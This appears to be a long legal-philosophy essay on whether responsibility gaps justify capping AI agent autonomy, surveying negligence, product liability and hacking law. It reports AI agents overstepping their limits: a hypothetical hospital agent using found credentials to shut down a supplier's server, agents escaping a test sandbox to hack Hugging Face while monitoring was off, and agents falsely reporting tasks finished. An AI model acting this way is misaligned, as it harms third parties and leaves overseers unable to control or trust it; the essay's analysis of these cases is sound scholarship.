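# Responsibility gaps as a reason for legal limits on the autonomy of AI agents

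## What is a responsibility gap, and how is it used to argue for limits on AI autonomy?

A responsibility gap exists when a harm seems to call for someone to answer for it, but no one meets the conditions for being responsible. The phrase goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), an article about machines that learn, and it gained much of its influence in the debate over autonomous weapons. Writers now also apply it to civilian AI agents. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions through tools, accounts or machines. Its autonomy is the extent to which it acts without a human directing or approving those actions. Autonomy in this sense implies nothing about free will.

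If AI agents can cause harm for which nobody is responsible, one might conclude that the law should cap their autonomy. A cap would forbid an agent to act beyond a certain degree of independence, however careful its makers and users are.

### A hospital and its agent

In a hypothetical case, a hospital group instructs an AI agent to cut its IT costs over two weeks. For several days the agent closes unused accounts and moves old files to cheaper storage, as the managers hoped. Then it finds login credentials for a supplier's server in a forgotten configuration file. Although nobody has asked it to touch the supplier's systems, the agent logs in, finds that the server adds to the group's monthly bill, and shuts it down. The server was sending test results to the wards, and patients are harmed before anyone restores it.

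The developer built the agent, the deployer (here the hospital group) put it to use, and the user, a manager in the IT department, typed the instruction. In this example, all three took reasonable care. If one of them had been careless, the case would be an ordinary one and there would be no responsibility gap.

Parts of the story have real counterparts. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave a handful of agents email accounts, file storage and unrestricted command-line access to their own virtual machines, and had twenty researchers probe them for two weeks. One agent, which was trying to keep a secret but had no tool for deleting emails, disabled its email client without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. Other agents reported tasks as finished when the state of the system showed otherwise. The study gives less support to the story's long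 stretch of unprompted work, because humans initiated most of what these agents did, and the agents rarely used the scheduling functions that would have let them carry on alone. More recently, Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, started from reports of agents that had escaped their containment and gained unauthorized access to other systems.

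### Responsibility and liability

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (Lauwaert and Oimann, 2025) separates several senses of "responsible" with the example of a scientist who drops a tube of poison and kills her colleagues. If she stumbled because a fly flew into her eye, she is responsible only in the sense that she caused the deaths. If she dropped the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible, meaning that she is a fitting target for blame and punishment. She also has a role responsibility, the duty to keep the laboratory safe, which she had before anything went wrong. In the hospital case, the agent caused the shutdown, but whether anyone is morally responsible for it is disputed.

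A person or company is legally responsible when a court can punish them or order them to pay. Legal responsibility often follows moral responsibility, but the law can make a company pay for harm that was nobody's fault, and people do blameworthy things that break no law. Answerability is a weaker notion than blame. A person is answerable for what happened if others can properly ask them to explain and justify it, even if they turn out to have a good explanation.

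Most of the legal argument concerns three forms of liability. Under fault-based liability, a defendant owes damages only for careless or intentional harm, so nobody owes anything in the hospital case as described. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even after taking all reasonable care. *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Asaro, 2016) uses the classic example of a tiger's keeper, who pays for any harm the tiger does if it gets loose. Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong, as an employer does for an employee. In Asaro's example of its limits, the employer pays if a delivery driver hits a parked car on the usual round, but not if the driver has taken the truck to visit a friend. An AI agent that leaves its task and enters a supplier's server looks a little like the driver who visits a friend, except that nobody can sue the agent.

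### How a learning machine takes control from its makers and users

Matthias starts from a condition shared by many accounts of responsibility, that a person is responsible for an action only if she knew the relevant facts, could freely decide what to do, and had other courses open to her. With ordinary machines, the operating manual shows who had this sort of control. It describes what the machine will do, and whoever switches the machine on accepts responsibility for that behaviour. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle that worked normally is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

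A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory disrupts this division. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. He misses an important meeting, which costs a good deal of money. The manufacturer can reasonably argue that the lift had changed its own settings in response to its passengers, and that no one at the factory could have predicted the result. A Mars rover that steers itself into a hole raises a similar problem for its operator, who gave no such command.

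Matthias describes a gradual loss of control. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers from which nobody can read the rules, so testing is the only way to find out what it will do. When a system learns by trial and error while in use, its maker has to permit mistakes because the system improves by making them. An autonomous agent also acts out of its maker's sight, so the maker may hear of a fault only long afterwards.

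Today's agents run on language models that did not exist in 2004, but the description still fits them fairly well. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could edit their own memory files and operating instructions, so their behaviour could change with use while the underlying model stayed the same. In the hospital case, the agent came across the decisive facts (the credentials, the supplier's server, the line on the bill) while doing its work, and neither the developer nor the manager had them in mind when making their own decisions.

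An obvious remedy is to have a person watch the machine. Matthias rejects this because people build such machines for places where no expert is available, or for tasks too fast for an expert to follow. If every machine could have its own expert, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". This argument seems too quick, because a manager who approves three drastic steps in two weeks costs far less than a team that does the whole job by hand. Proposals for human approval rely on this difference.

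Matthias did not argue for a cap on autonomy. According to the article, society must either give up learning machines, which Matthias calls unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. Matthias also accepts that nobody is responsible for some losses. If a technician on Earth is steering a rover by remote control, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and loses it in a sandstorm, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. A responsibility gap therefore requires a harm for which we think someone ought to answer, and people can disagree about which harms those are.

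### Four gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think that Matthias described only one of several gaps, which they call the culpability gap. In this gap, something has gone wrong but no one deserves the blame, because no one intended it, foresaw it or had enough control to prevent it. Their example is a crash involving an automated driving system that was avoidable in principle but that no individual could have predicted or prevented. The hospital case is another example of this gap.

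People owe one another reasons for what they do, at least some of the time, and a moral accountability gap arises when they cannot give those reasons. For example, a doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to tell her patient why she reached the diagnosis. The hospital's IT manager would have much the same problem with a patient's family.

Public officials owe explanations to a wider audience. The authors describe a public accountability gap that opens when discretion moves from officials to programmers and data analysts, many of them in private firms, whose work the public cannot easily examine. They cite Virginia Eubanks's account of contractors who could not or would not explain the mistakes of the digital systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits.

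The active responsibility gap arises before any harm occurs, when the people who design or use AI do not see their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. An example is a manager at an IT company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that reducing their bad effects is somebody else's job.

These distinctions matter for a cap because the gaps call for different remedies. Better records and more explainable systems might largely close the accountability gaps, and training and clearer duties would help with active responsibility. None of these remedies obviously requires limiting what an agent may do. The argument for a cap rests mainly on the culpability gap, which arises when no person had enough control over an action to deserve blame for it.

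Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that this problem is older than learning machines. Bureaucracies and large companies have long done harm through so many people that no individual seems to blame, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Lauwaert and Oimann would not count that as a responsibility gap. Their example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Several people were responsible, and it was hard to work out how much responsibility each of them bore. In a true gap, even a good investigation would find no one responsible. Lauwaert and Oimann go on to argue that AI need not create gaps of this kind. Their distinction is more useful for deciding whether to restrict a technology, since better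 logs and clearer contracts can often resolve many-hands cases. If the hospital case only looked like a gap because nobody had recorded who granted which permission, it would make more sense to require those records than to cap the AI's autonomy.

### The argument in steps

The case for a cap runs as follows.

1. Some autonomous action by AI agents leaves no one responsible for the harm it does.
2. No one should impose such risks on others without someone to answer for them.
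3. No other, less restrictive measure can close the gap.
4. So the law should limit the autonomy.

"Responsible" in step 1 can be read morally or legally, and the choice affects the rest of the argument. Matthias mostly treats the two together. But a court might well order someone to compensate the hospital's patients even though nobody deserves blame. Step 1 would then be true in the moral sense but false in the legal sense, so a defender of the cap has to say which kind of responsibility the patients are owed.

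Step 2 is a moral claim, and critics reply that people already live with bridges and buildings that sometimes collapse through nobody's fault. Step 3 compares remedies, and several writers who accept something like step 1 prefer remedies other than limits on autonomy. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, discusses a case similar to the hospital one, in which a user gives an agent a lawful goal, but the agent exceeds its instructions and commits a crime. The agent has no legal personality and no guilty mind, and neither the developer nor the user could predict what it would do. Krook concludes that criminal law has a responsibility gap and proposes filling it with new liability, including strict liability, for users, developers and the people whom agents hire.

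Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, discuss the harder case of an agent that earns enough to pay its own server costs and is still running years after its owner's death. They would consider giving such an agent a limited legal personality, modelled on maritime law, which lets a court arrest and sell a ship when it cannot reach the owner. In Burgess's view, the agent's owner already has ultimate responsibility, and limits on what agents may do are a policy choice.

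The move from step 3 to step 4 also assumes, though the list doesn't say so, that limiting autonomy would deal with the gap. A rule might stop the agent from taking a dangerous action, so that there is no harm to answer for. Or it might put a person back in control of that action, so that someone can answer for any harm that follows. The second claim is more ambitious, because it holds only if the person understands what they are approving. Someone who approves a server shutdown, for example, must understand what the server does.

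### Sparrow and Human Rights Watch on autonomous weapons

Every part of this argument appeared in the debate about weapons before it was applied to office software. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when an AI does it.

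Sparrow argues that the more autonomous a weapon is, the more it can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. If they were not negligent, blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer accepted the risk of sending the weapon out, much as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow grants this comparison for a weapon that is merely unreliable, but if the weapon really selects its own targets, the officer would be taking the blame for decisions the officer did not control. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that would move us, and no foreseeable machine could. Sparrow compares such weapons with child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders do not control them, yet are too young to bear full responsibility.

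Sparrow's version of step 2 comes from the ethics of war. It holds that a just war requires that "someone can be justly held responsible for deaths that occur", and that fighting without meeting this condition treats the enemy "like vermin". Sparrow allows that accidents happen in war and that some deaths will have no culprit, but objects to a kind of weapon for which it is typically impossible to find a responsible person.

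Sparrow also accepts that an army could name the officer as the responsible party, but the officer would then be punished for something outside the officer's control. Deploying the weapon is therefore unfair either to the people it may kill or to the officer. The same problem arises in the hospital, where the law can always designate someone but may not be able to do so fairly. Whether it can may depend on whether the designated party loses money or goes to prison.

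Sparrow's conclusion was about what it is ethical to deploy. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), published jointly with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, used the same reasoning to make a demand of governments. It supports step 1 with a detailed legal analysis. A weapon cannot have the intention that a crime requires. A commander is responsible for a subordinate's crime only if the commander had reason to know of it and failed to prevent or punish it. Commanders have little opportunity to do either when a machine acts too fast to interrupt and cannot be punished. Civil claims are also unlikely to succeed, largely because US law shields the armed forces and their contractors from most lawsuits over combat.

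For step 3, Human Rights Watch rejects compensation without proof of fault as a substitute. It argues that "No-fault compensation is not the same as accountability", because victims would get money but no one would be condemned or deterred. It also rejects limited, regulated use, arguing that armies would not keep within the limits. It concludes that "states should eliminate this accountability gap by adopting an international ban", which is the strongest form of step 4, a cap of zero for one class of machine.

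### From weapons to civilian agents

In 2016 Asaro, citing Human Rights Watch, extended the problem to civilian software. One example is a shopping program, created as an art project, that bought illegal goods on the dark web. Asaro traces the difficulty to a combination of two features, either of which would be manageable alone. A learning agent can behave unpredictably, while product liability law depends on what a manufacturer could foresee. The agent also acts on its own but is not a person whom the law can hold to account. Asaro's list of possible responses by society includes the precautionary approach, which is to prohibit autonomous agents "because of their risks and uncertainties".

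Davey (2016), in *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, reports that Asaro prefers to prohibit the automation of decisions to use violent and lethal force, and to manage the safety risks of everything else. Asaro does not recommend prohibition for civilian systems because it would block many useful ones. He thinks that whoever uses a weapon bears a special burden because it is meant to do harm, and a civilian whom a weapon wrongly targets has no real legal recourse. Later writers use the term "responsibility gap" without Asaro's distinction between weapons and other systems. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) applies it to the law of civil wrongs in general, where AI systems can cause harm but remain objects that cannot be liable for it, and Krook applies it to the crimes of commercial agents.

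The civilian argument has the same form as the military one, but it cannot use all the same premises. Sparrow's second step depends on what we owe to people we set out to kill, and much of Human Rights Watch's first step depends on immunities that protect armies. Neither applies to a hospital group, which intends no one any harm and which patients can sue. The civilian argument therefore needs its own reasons for thinking that patients, customers and bystanders are owed someone to blame, and its own evidence that the courts would fail them.

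### No one to answer, or too much harm

This argument is easy to confuse with a simpler one, that autonomous agents are too dangerous to leave alone, because advocates often make both at once. Human Rights Watch (2012) listed the accountability gap directly after the worry that robots would make it easier to go to war, and *Mind the Gap* mentions it alongside the prospect of an arms race and of machines that cannot tell soldiers from civilians.

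Two changes to the hospital case show that the argument from danger and the argument from the gap are separate. Suppose first that agents of this kind harm far fewer patients than the human contractors who used to do the same work. The argument from danger then favours using more of them, but the argument from the gap is unaffected, because the patients whom the agent does harm still have no one to answer to them. The same is true of Sparrow's child soldiers. A child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height, but the problem of responsibility would remain. Now suppose instead that the agent is as dangerous as ever, but the developer has publicly accepted full responsibility for whatever it does, has the money to pay, and can fairly be blamed. The gap is then closed, but the argument from danger still applies.

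The two reasons overlap on deterrence. When Harvard Law School announced *Mind the Gap*, it summarized the consequences of the gap as "No accountability means no deterrence of future crimes, no retribution for victims". Victims are owed retribution whether or not it makes anyone safer. Deterrence matters because it prevents harm, so a defender of caps who relies on it is arguing from danger and has to show that developers and deployers take less care when they expect to escape blame.

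The reason for a cap on autonomy also affects which actions it should restrict. A legislature worried about danger would restrict the actions that could do the most damage, regardless of who would answer for them. One worried about the responsibility gap would restrict actions for which nobody could fairly answer, and might not restrict a risky agent if someone could fairly answer for what it did.

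### Three kinds of cap

A rule of human authorization would require a named person to approve each consequential action before the agent takes it. A statute would define consequential actions as those with serious or hard-to-reverse effects on people, property or rights. A ban on long-horizon operation would forbid agents from working for many steps, or for a long time, without a human check. Licensing by level of autonomy would allow an agent only as much independence as a regulator had approved, perhaps on a scale like the one *Agents of Chaos* borrows, which runs from L0 (no autonomy) to L5 (full autonomy). In the hospital case, the first rule would have required someone to approve the shutdown, the second would have required the agent to stop and report well before the two weeks were up, and the third would have required the group to have an agent licensed for that much independence before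 handing over the job.

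## Can an AI agent cause harm for which no one is legally responsible?

In its legal form, step 1 of the argument is that an AI agent can do harm for which no court could punish anyone or order anyone to pay. A good deal of US policy now depends on whether this is true, because the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules, and any gaps in existing law would leave gaps in that policy. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that making creators liable is the best guarantee of safety.

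In the hospital case, the injured patients and the supplier whose server the agent shut down could sue for negligence, bring a product liability claim, or try to hold the hospital liable as an employer. A prosecutor could also consider criminal charges. The law varies between countries, and most of what follows is American law because the best-documented real incident happened in the United States.

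### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running on several OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well those models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had intended to keep the agents off the internet. Many of them were stuck on tasks that none of its models had solved. They found a way online, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and searched other companies' servers for the answers. Most already had the answer they needed, but they continued because they wrongly believed the automated grader would require more.

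Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 of them took part in compromising Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI traced the break-in to its own models on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

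OpenAI called these "dangerous actions that no human directed". The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* recounts that Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own agents had hacked companies during tests. Agents at several companies have now done what might have seemed contrived in the hospital story, entering a stranger's computer on their own initiative while carrying out a lawful task.

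### Negligence

A patient who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused an injury of a foreseeable kind. In the hospital case, everyone is assumed to have taken reasonable care, so her claim fails. It is less clear how often that assumption would be true in a real case.

This is probably uncommon. A court would ask why the agent's account could reach the supplier's network, why working credentials were sitting in a configuration file, and whether anyone had looked at the agent's activity log in the days before the shutdown. It is usually enough for the patient to prove that a careful person would have foreseen harm of the same general type, even if nobody foresaw this exact chain of events. The manufacturer of Matthias's lift could plausibly say that nobody had imagined its behaviour, but after the summer of 2026,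 a company that gives an agent broad access can't easily say the same about an agent that uses credentials it happens to find.

Fault seems even easier to find in the Hugging Face incident. In late May, more than a month before the attack, an internal OpenAI team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. OpenAI had software that monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI also found afterwards that the setup it uses for ChatGPT customers could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These facts would be strong evidence for Hugging Face in a lawsuit. OpenAI might reply that it had a good reason to reduce the safeguards, which was to measure what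 the models could do, and that the warning signs are clearer in hindsight.

American courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses, where the defendant's carelessness injured nobody and damaged no property. This limit could matter more to Hugging Face or the supplier than to the patients. It has nothing to do with autonomy, because it would equally protect the employer of a careless human engineer.

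Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University who testified at the same hearing, was fairly optimistic about civil claims. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) quotes Ohm calling the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" to apply old principles to new situations. Ohm still wanted legislation, and told Liu that without it there would be "a lot of confusing case law".

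### Product liability

Product liability comes closer to covering a case in which everyone was careful. If a product leaves the factory with an unintended flaw, the maker is liable even if its quality control was excellent. That rule fits a language model badly, because the hospital received the model the developer meant to ship. The patients would have to argue that the design was defective. In many American states, they would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury.

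An alternative design is easy to describe here: an agent that stops and asks before using credentials that nobody gave it. Experts would then argue about whether the developer could have built it at an acceptable cost and how reliably it would have stopped. This inquiry resembles one for negligence, although the court examines the product and need not identify which employee made a bad decision. The patients would lose their case if no better design was available.

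American courts have also not settled whether software is a product. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, said of AI agents, "At the end of the day, they're a product," according to Roll Call. But product liability generally covers things that a business sells or distributes. OpenAI had built the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack for internal research and never released it, so Hugging Face would struggle to use product liability law even if Hawley is right.

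### Employees and tools

Suppose a hospital employee had logged in to the supplier's server and shut it down to save money. If the employee was negligent, the patients could hold the hospital vicariously liable without showing that it had hired or supervised him badly. The fact that he overstepped would probably not excuse the hospital, because he was trying to do what it had asked of him, unlike the delivery driver who takes the truck to visit a friend.

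The same claim fails against a hospital that used an AI agent, whatever the agent's job was, because vicarious liability requires someone else's wrong and software cannot legally commit one. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even if the program malfunctions unexpectedly. The hospital is therefore liable if it was careless in choosing, setting up or monitoring the agent, much as it would be if its boiler had exploded.

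A hospital that replaces an employee with an AI agent therefore sheds a liability it used to carry, even though patients face the same danger and had no say in the change. The agent's autonomy seems to contribute more to this gap than to any other civil gap, because a conventional program could not have taken over the employee's discretionary decisions.

In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), the law professor Deven Desai and the computer scientist Mark Riedl oppose legal personhood for AI agents and hold that humans are responsible for what the agents do. They also think rogue behaviour is less likely than other legal scholars fear. An agent acts by connecting to other software, and the people who design those connections can restrict what it does, perhaps more effectively than legal rules restrict human agents.

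Good software design would make cases like the hospital one rarer, but it would not prevent them all. The supplier's server let the agent in because the agent's credentials were valid, and the agents at OpenAI got out through previously unknown flaws in the software around them. "Humans are responsible" is true in law only when some rule makes a particular human or company responsible, and negligence law does not do that in the hospital case.

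Courts can sometimes deal with an agent's actions by looking at the company behind it. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent logged in to customers' Amazon accounts with their permission and shopped for them. The court granted a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. According to Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm advisory, the court focused mainly on whether the access continued after Amazon had expressly revoked permission, and did not ask whether a human had directed each visit. That approach works well against a company that has been warned, but nobody had told the hospital to keep its agent away from the supplier's server.

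### California's rule against blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not plead that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Assembly Bill 316 added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46. The bill became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

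The defence that California abolished has some basis in older law. An independent and unexpected act by someone else can break the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the injury. If the hospital had carelessly given its agent far too much access, it might have argued that the agent's own decision to enter the supplier's server broke that link. California no longer allows that argument.

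Defendants can still present other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. They can also argue that other people or companies were at fault, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation. So a developer cannot argue that the agent acted autonomously, but can argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. These arguments overlap considerably, and California's courts will have to decide how far a developer can rely on the agent's autonomy to show that its actions were unforeseeable.

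AB 316 removes a defence but does not create liability without fault. As the California Legislature (2025) noted in its analysis of the bill, people in the state were already liable for injuries they cause through a "want of ordinary care". A patient must still prove that want of care, or a defective product. The bill would therefore help patients whose hospital had been careless and blamed the agent, but not patients in the case as originally described.

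### Crimes that require intent

Existing law has the most difficulty with crimes that require intent. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant knew at the time about the facts that made the access unauthorized. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

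In the hospital, the manager did not know that the agent had found credentials. At OpenAI, something like the required awareness existed only in the agents' written reasoning. One agent wrote that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized". Others described the activity as unethical and declined to join in. If a human hacker had left such notes, prosecutors would have had their proof that the hacker knew. But no human wrote these notes, and the software that might have alerted someone to them was not running.

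Ohm made the same point to the senators with a thought experiment. If "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident, Ohm said in testimony that Johnson quotes, the result would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". The substitution matters because a company has no mind, so American courts convict it by attributing to it the intent of an employee who was acting on its behalf. When an AI agent acted instead of an employee, the courts have no intent to attribute.

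Prosecutors could try to charge the developer as an accomplice, but an essay in Just Security explains that this generally requires specific intent to further the crime. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not pursue a charge over these attacks under the current statute. In June 2026 President Trump ordered prosecutors to prioritize AI-enabled hacking, but the order did not widen the offence.

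The lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) think in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company might still be liable for disabling safeguards on a highly capable model and leaving the model some connection to the outside world. They rely on a clause of the statute that covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. They also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. However, Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI wanted its models to attack targets inside a closed test.

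Wilful blindness is a better prospect. This doctrine treats people as knowing what they took deliberate steps not to find out. Alston & Bird suggest that it could apply to an organisation that deploys powerful agents and avoids asking how they get their results. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who spoke to Johnson, goes further, arguing that only the first company could say it did not know its agents would do this, and that after a second, third or fourth incident the attacks are at least "knowing". This argument seems too broad. Car manufacturers know that some of their cars will kill people, but nobody concludes that they knowingly commit each killing. A court would probably want evidence that someone at the company knew, or chose not to know, about the particular intrusion.

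Victims can also sue under the hacking statute, but only over a violation of it, so the lack of intent can defeat a civil claim too. A lawsuit may test the same problem under state law. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. Liu reports that the group seeks a court order against further intrusions but no damages, and that OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

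In October 2026 Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, said that an agent might do something that would count as a crime for a human, and yet "no one could be liable under current law" (quoted by Stanciuc from a Bloomberg report). Weil appears to be right about crimes of intent, but the remark holds for liability in general only when the civil claims fail too. Some crimes also require less than intent. If a patient had died because managers ignored glaring warnings about the agent, a prosecutor could consider manslaughter without showing that anyone wanted the server to go down.

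Congress could rewrite the hacking statute, and members have drafted several bills on liability. But Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, found that the parties were still divided in December over whether the problem was a lack of laws or a failure to enforce existing ones.

### The Accountability Horizon

A legislature could close any of these gaps by changing the rules. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) argues that other gaps cannot be closed this way. It offers a mathematical proof that, once AI agents are autonomous enough, no division of responsibility among individuals can meet four conditions. In the proof, each participant, human or AI, receives a share of the responsibility for each type of outcome. The conditions, called axioms in the paper, are as follows.

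1. Attributability: anyone who has a share made some causal difference to the outcome.
2. Foreseeability bound: nobody's share is larger than the probability of the outcome as they could have judged it when they acted.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one participant's share reaches some minimum size.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The paper measures two kinds of autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent's executive autonomy is the probability that it acts outside the range its human supervisor would approve. Its epistemic autonomy is the fraction of the information in its beliefs that the supervisor's beliefs do not share. Compound autonomy is the product of the two. Even an agent that often takes actions its supervisor would not approve therefore has a compound autonomy of zero if the supervisor can tell exactly what it believes.

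The theorem applies when people and AI agents influence one another in a loop, as when a doctor corrects a diagnostic system and the system adjusts its next diagnosis. C_min is the smallest loop that contains at least one human and at least one AI agent, and |C_min| is the number of participants in it. The authors argue that some outcomes depend only on the members of this loop, so by the first condition only they can have a share. Let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in such loops. According to the paper, no member can foresee these outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ, so by the second condition no member's share can exceed 1 − Λ. All the shares together then come to at most |C_min| × (1 − Λ). They must add up to 1, which is impossible if

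Λ > 1 − 1/|C_min|.

This threshold is the accountability horizon. Suppose the hospital's manager reads the agent's report every evening and adjusts its instructions, so that the two form a loop. The threshold is then 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. If the agent's executive autonomy is 0.8 and its epistemic autonomy is 0.9, its compound autonomy is 0.72, which is above the threshold. Neither party can have more than 28% of the responsibility, so their shares total at most 56%, and at least 44% is left over. In the paper's medical example, a loop of one doctor and two AI agents, compound autonomy is 0.175, well below the threshold of about 0.667. In its trading firm example, compound autonomy is 0.621, just below the same threshold.

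Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 random systems, each with five humans and five AI agents. Responsibility was left over in every system that had a loop and exceeded its threshold, and in none that fell below it. They acknowledge that this tests only the model's internal consistency. The test could hardly have produced a different result, because they calculated the leftover responsibility from the formula they were testing.

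The theorem does not show that the law must leave a gap, because the law can reject the second condition, as strict liability does. The keeper of an escaped tiger must pay for all the damage, however unlikely the escape seemed. The paper lists giving up the conditions on causation and foresight as one way to avoid the impossibility.

Ordinary fault-based law rejects the condition too. Someone who plays Russian roulette by firing at another person foresees a one-in-six chance of killing them, but if the person dies, no court would reduce the shooter's responsibility to one-sixth. In negligence, foreseeability is a threshold. If a harm was foreseeable enough that a careful person would have guarded against it, the defendant can owe full damages.

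Even if one accepts all four conditions, the horizon seems to be in the wrong place. The theorem lets AI agents hold shares of responsibility, which is of little use to a patient who wants a person held responsible. In the medical example, the doctor's share can be at most 82.5%, so at least 17.5% falls on software, yet the system still counts as governable. The threshold also rises as the loop grows, from 0.5 for two participants to 0.9 for ten, so adding people makes responsibility easier to allocate. People who have tried to assign blame for a disaster at a large company would expect the opposite. If the hospital's agent works for two weeks without any response from a human, there is no loop and the theorem does not apply, though advocates of a cap worry most about this kind of operation.

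The proof also has a weak step. Tibebu and Shemtaga infer that because there is a limit on how much a participant can learn about the agent, there is a limit on the probability the participant can assign to the outcome. This doesn't follow in general, because a manager who knows nothing about an agent's reasoning can still confidently predict an outcome that happens nearly every time.

The theorem quantifies the conflict Sparrow described between blaming people fairly and using unpredictable machines. Criminal law comes closest to accepting the second condition, since it does not generally allow people to be convicted of serious crimes for events they neither intended nor knew about.

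### How wide the gap is

In civil law the gap is real but fairly narrow. It consists mainly of cases in which every person and company took reasonable care and no better design was available, and it is widest where an agent has replaced an employee for whose mistakes the employer would have paid. The gap should shrink as incidents accumulate, because each one makes the next easier to foresee, but only if people hear about them. Liu reports that Senator Andy Kim worried at the hearing that many incidents may never become public. Cohen and colleagues report that two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed until Anthropic reviewed its own records. A patient may also lose a good claim because the evidence is in logs that she cannot interpret, though that is a failure of proof rather than a gap in responsibility.

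The gap is wide in criminal law. No one is criminally responsible for most intrusions, thefts and frauds that an agent commits if no human intended them or deliberately avoided knowing about them. Where the crime requires intent, even extreme carelessness by the company is not enough for a conviction. Patients would have a reasonable chance of compensation in most realistic versions of the hospital case, but almost certainly no one would be convicted of breaking into the supplier's server.

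## Is a responsibility gap a good enough reason to restrict autonomy?

Step 2 of the argument is the moral claim that no one should impose the risks of autonomous agents on other people without someone to answer for the harm. Danaher (2022) observes in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that most philosophers who write about responsibility gaps assume the gaps are bad. But a cap on autonomy would also forbid agents that do far more good than harm, so the case for a cap has to show that the gaps are bad enough to justify giving up that good.

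### Whether there is a gap at all

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that such gaps exist. As Danaher summarizes the argument, if we can trace the harm to a human, that human is responsible. If we can't, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then it was a mistake to demand a culprit, and there is no gap. On this view, the patients in the hospital case may be angry, but their anger has no proper target, like anger at a lightning strike.

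Tigard does not think an opaque machine prevents us from asking questions. People often cannot explain their own decisions, for example because of implicit bias, but "this has not stopped us from demanding answers from them" (Tigard, quoted in Søgaard and Stamatiou, *Mele's Digital Zygote*, 2025). The patients could question the manager and the developer, and judge from the answers whether either was at fault.

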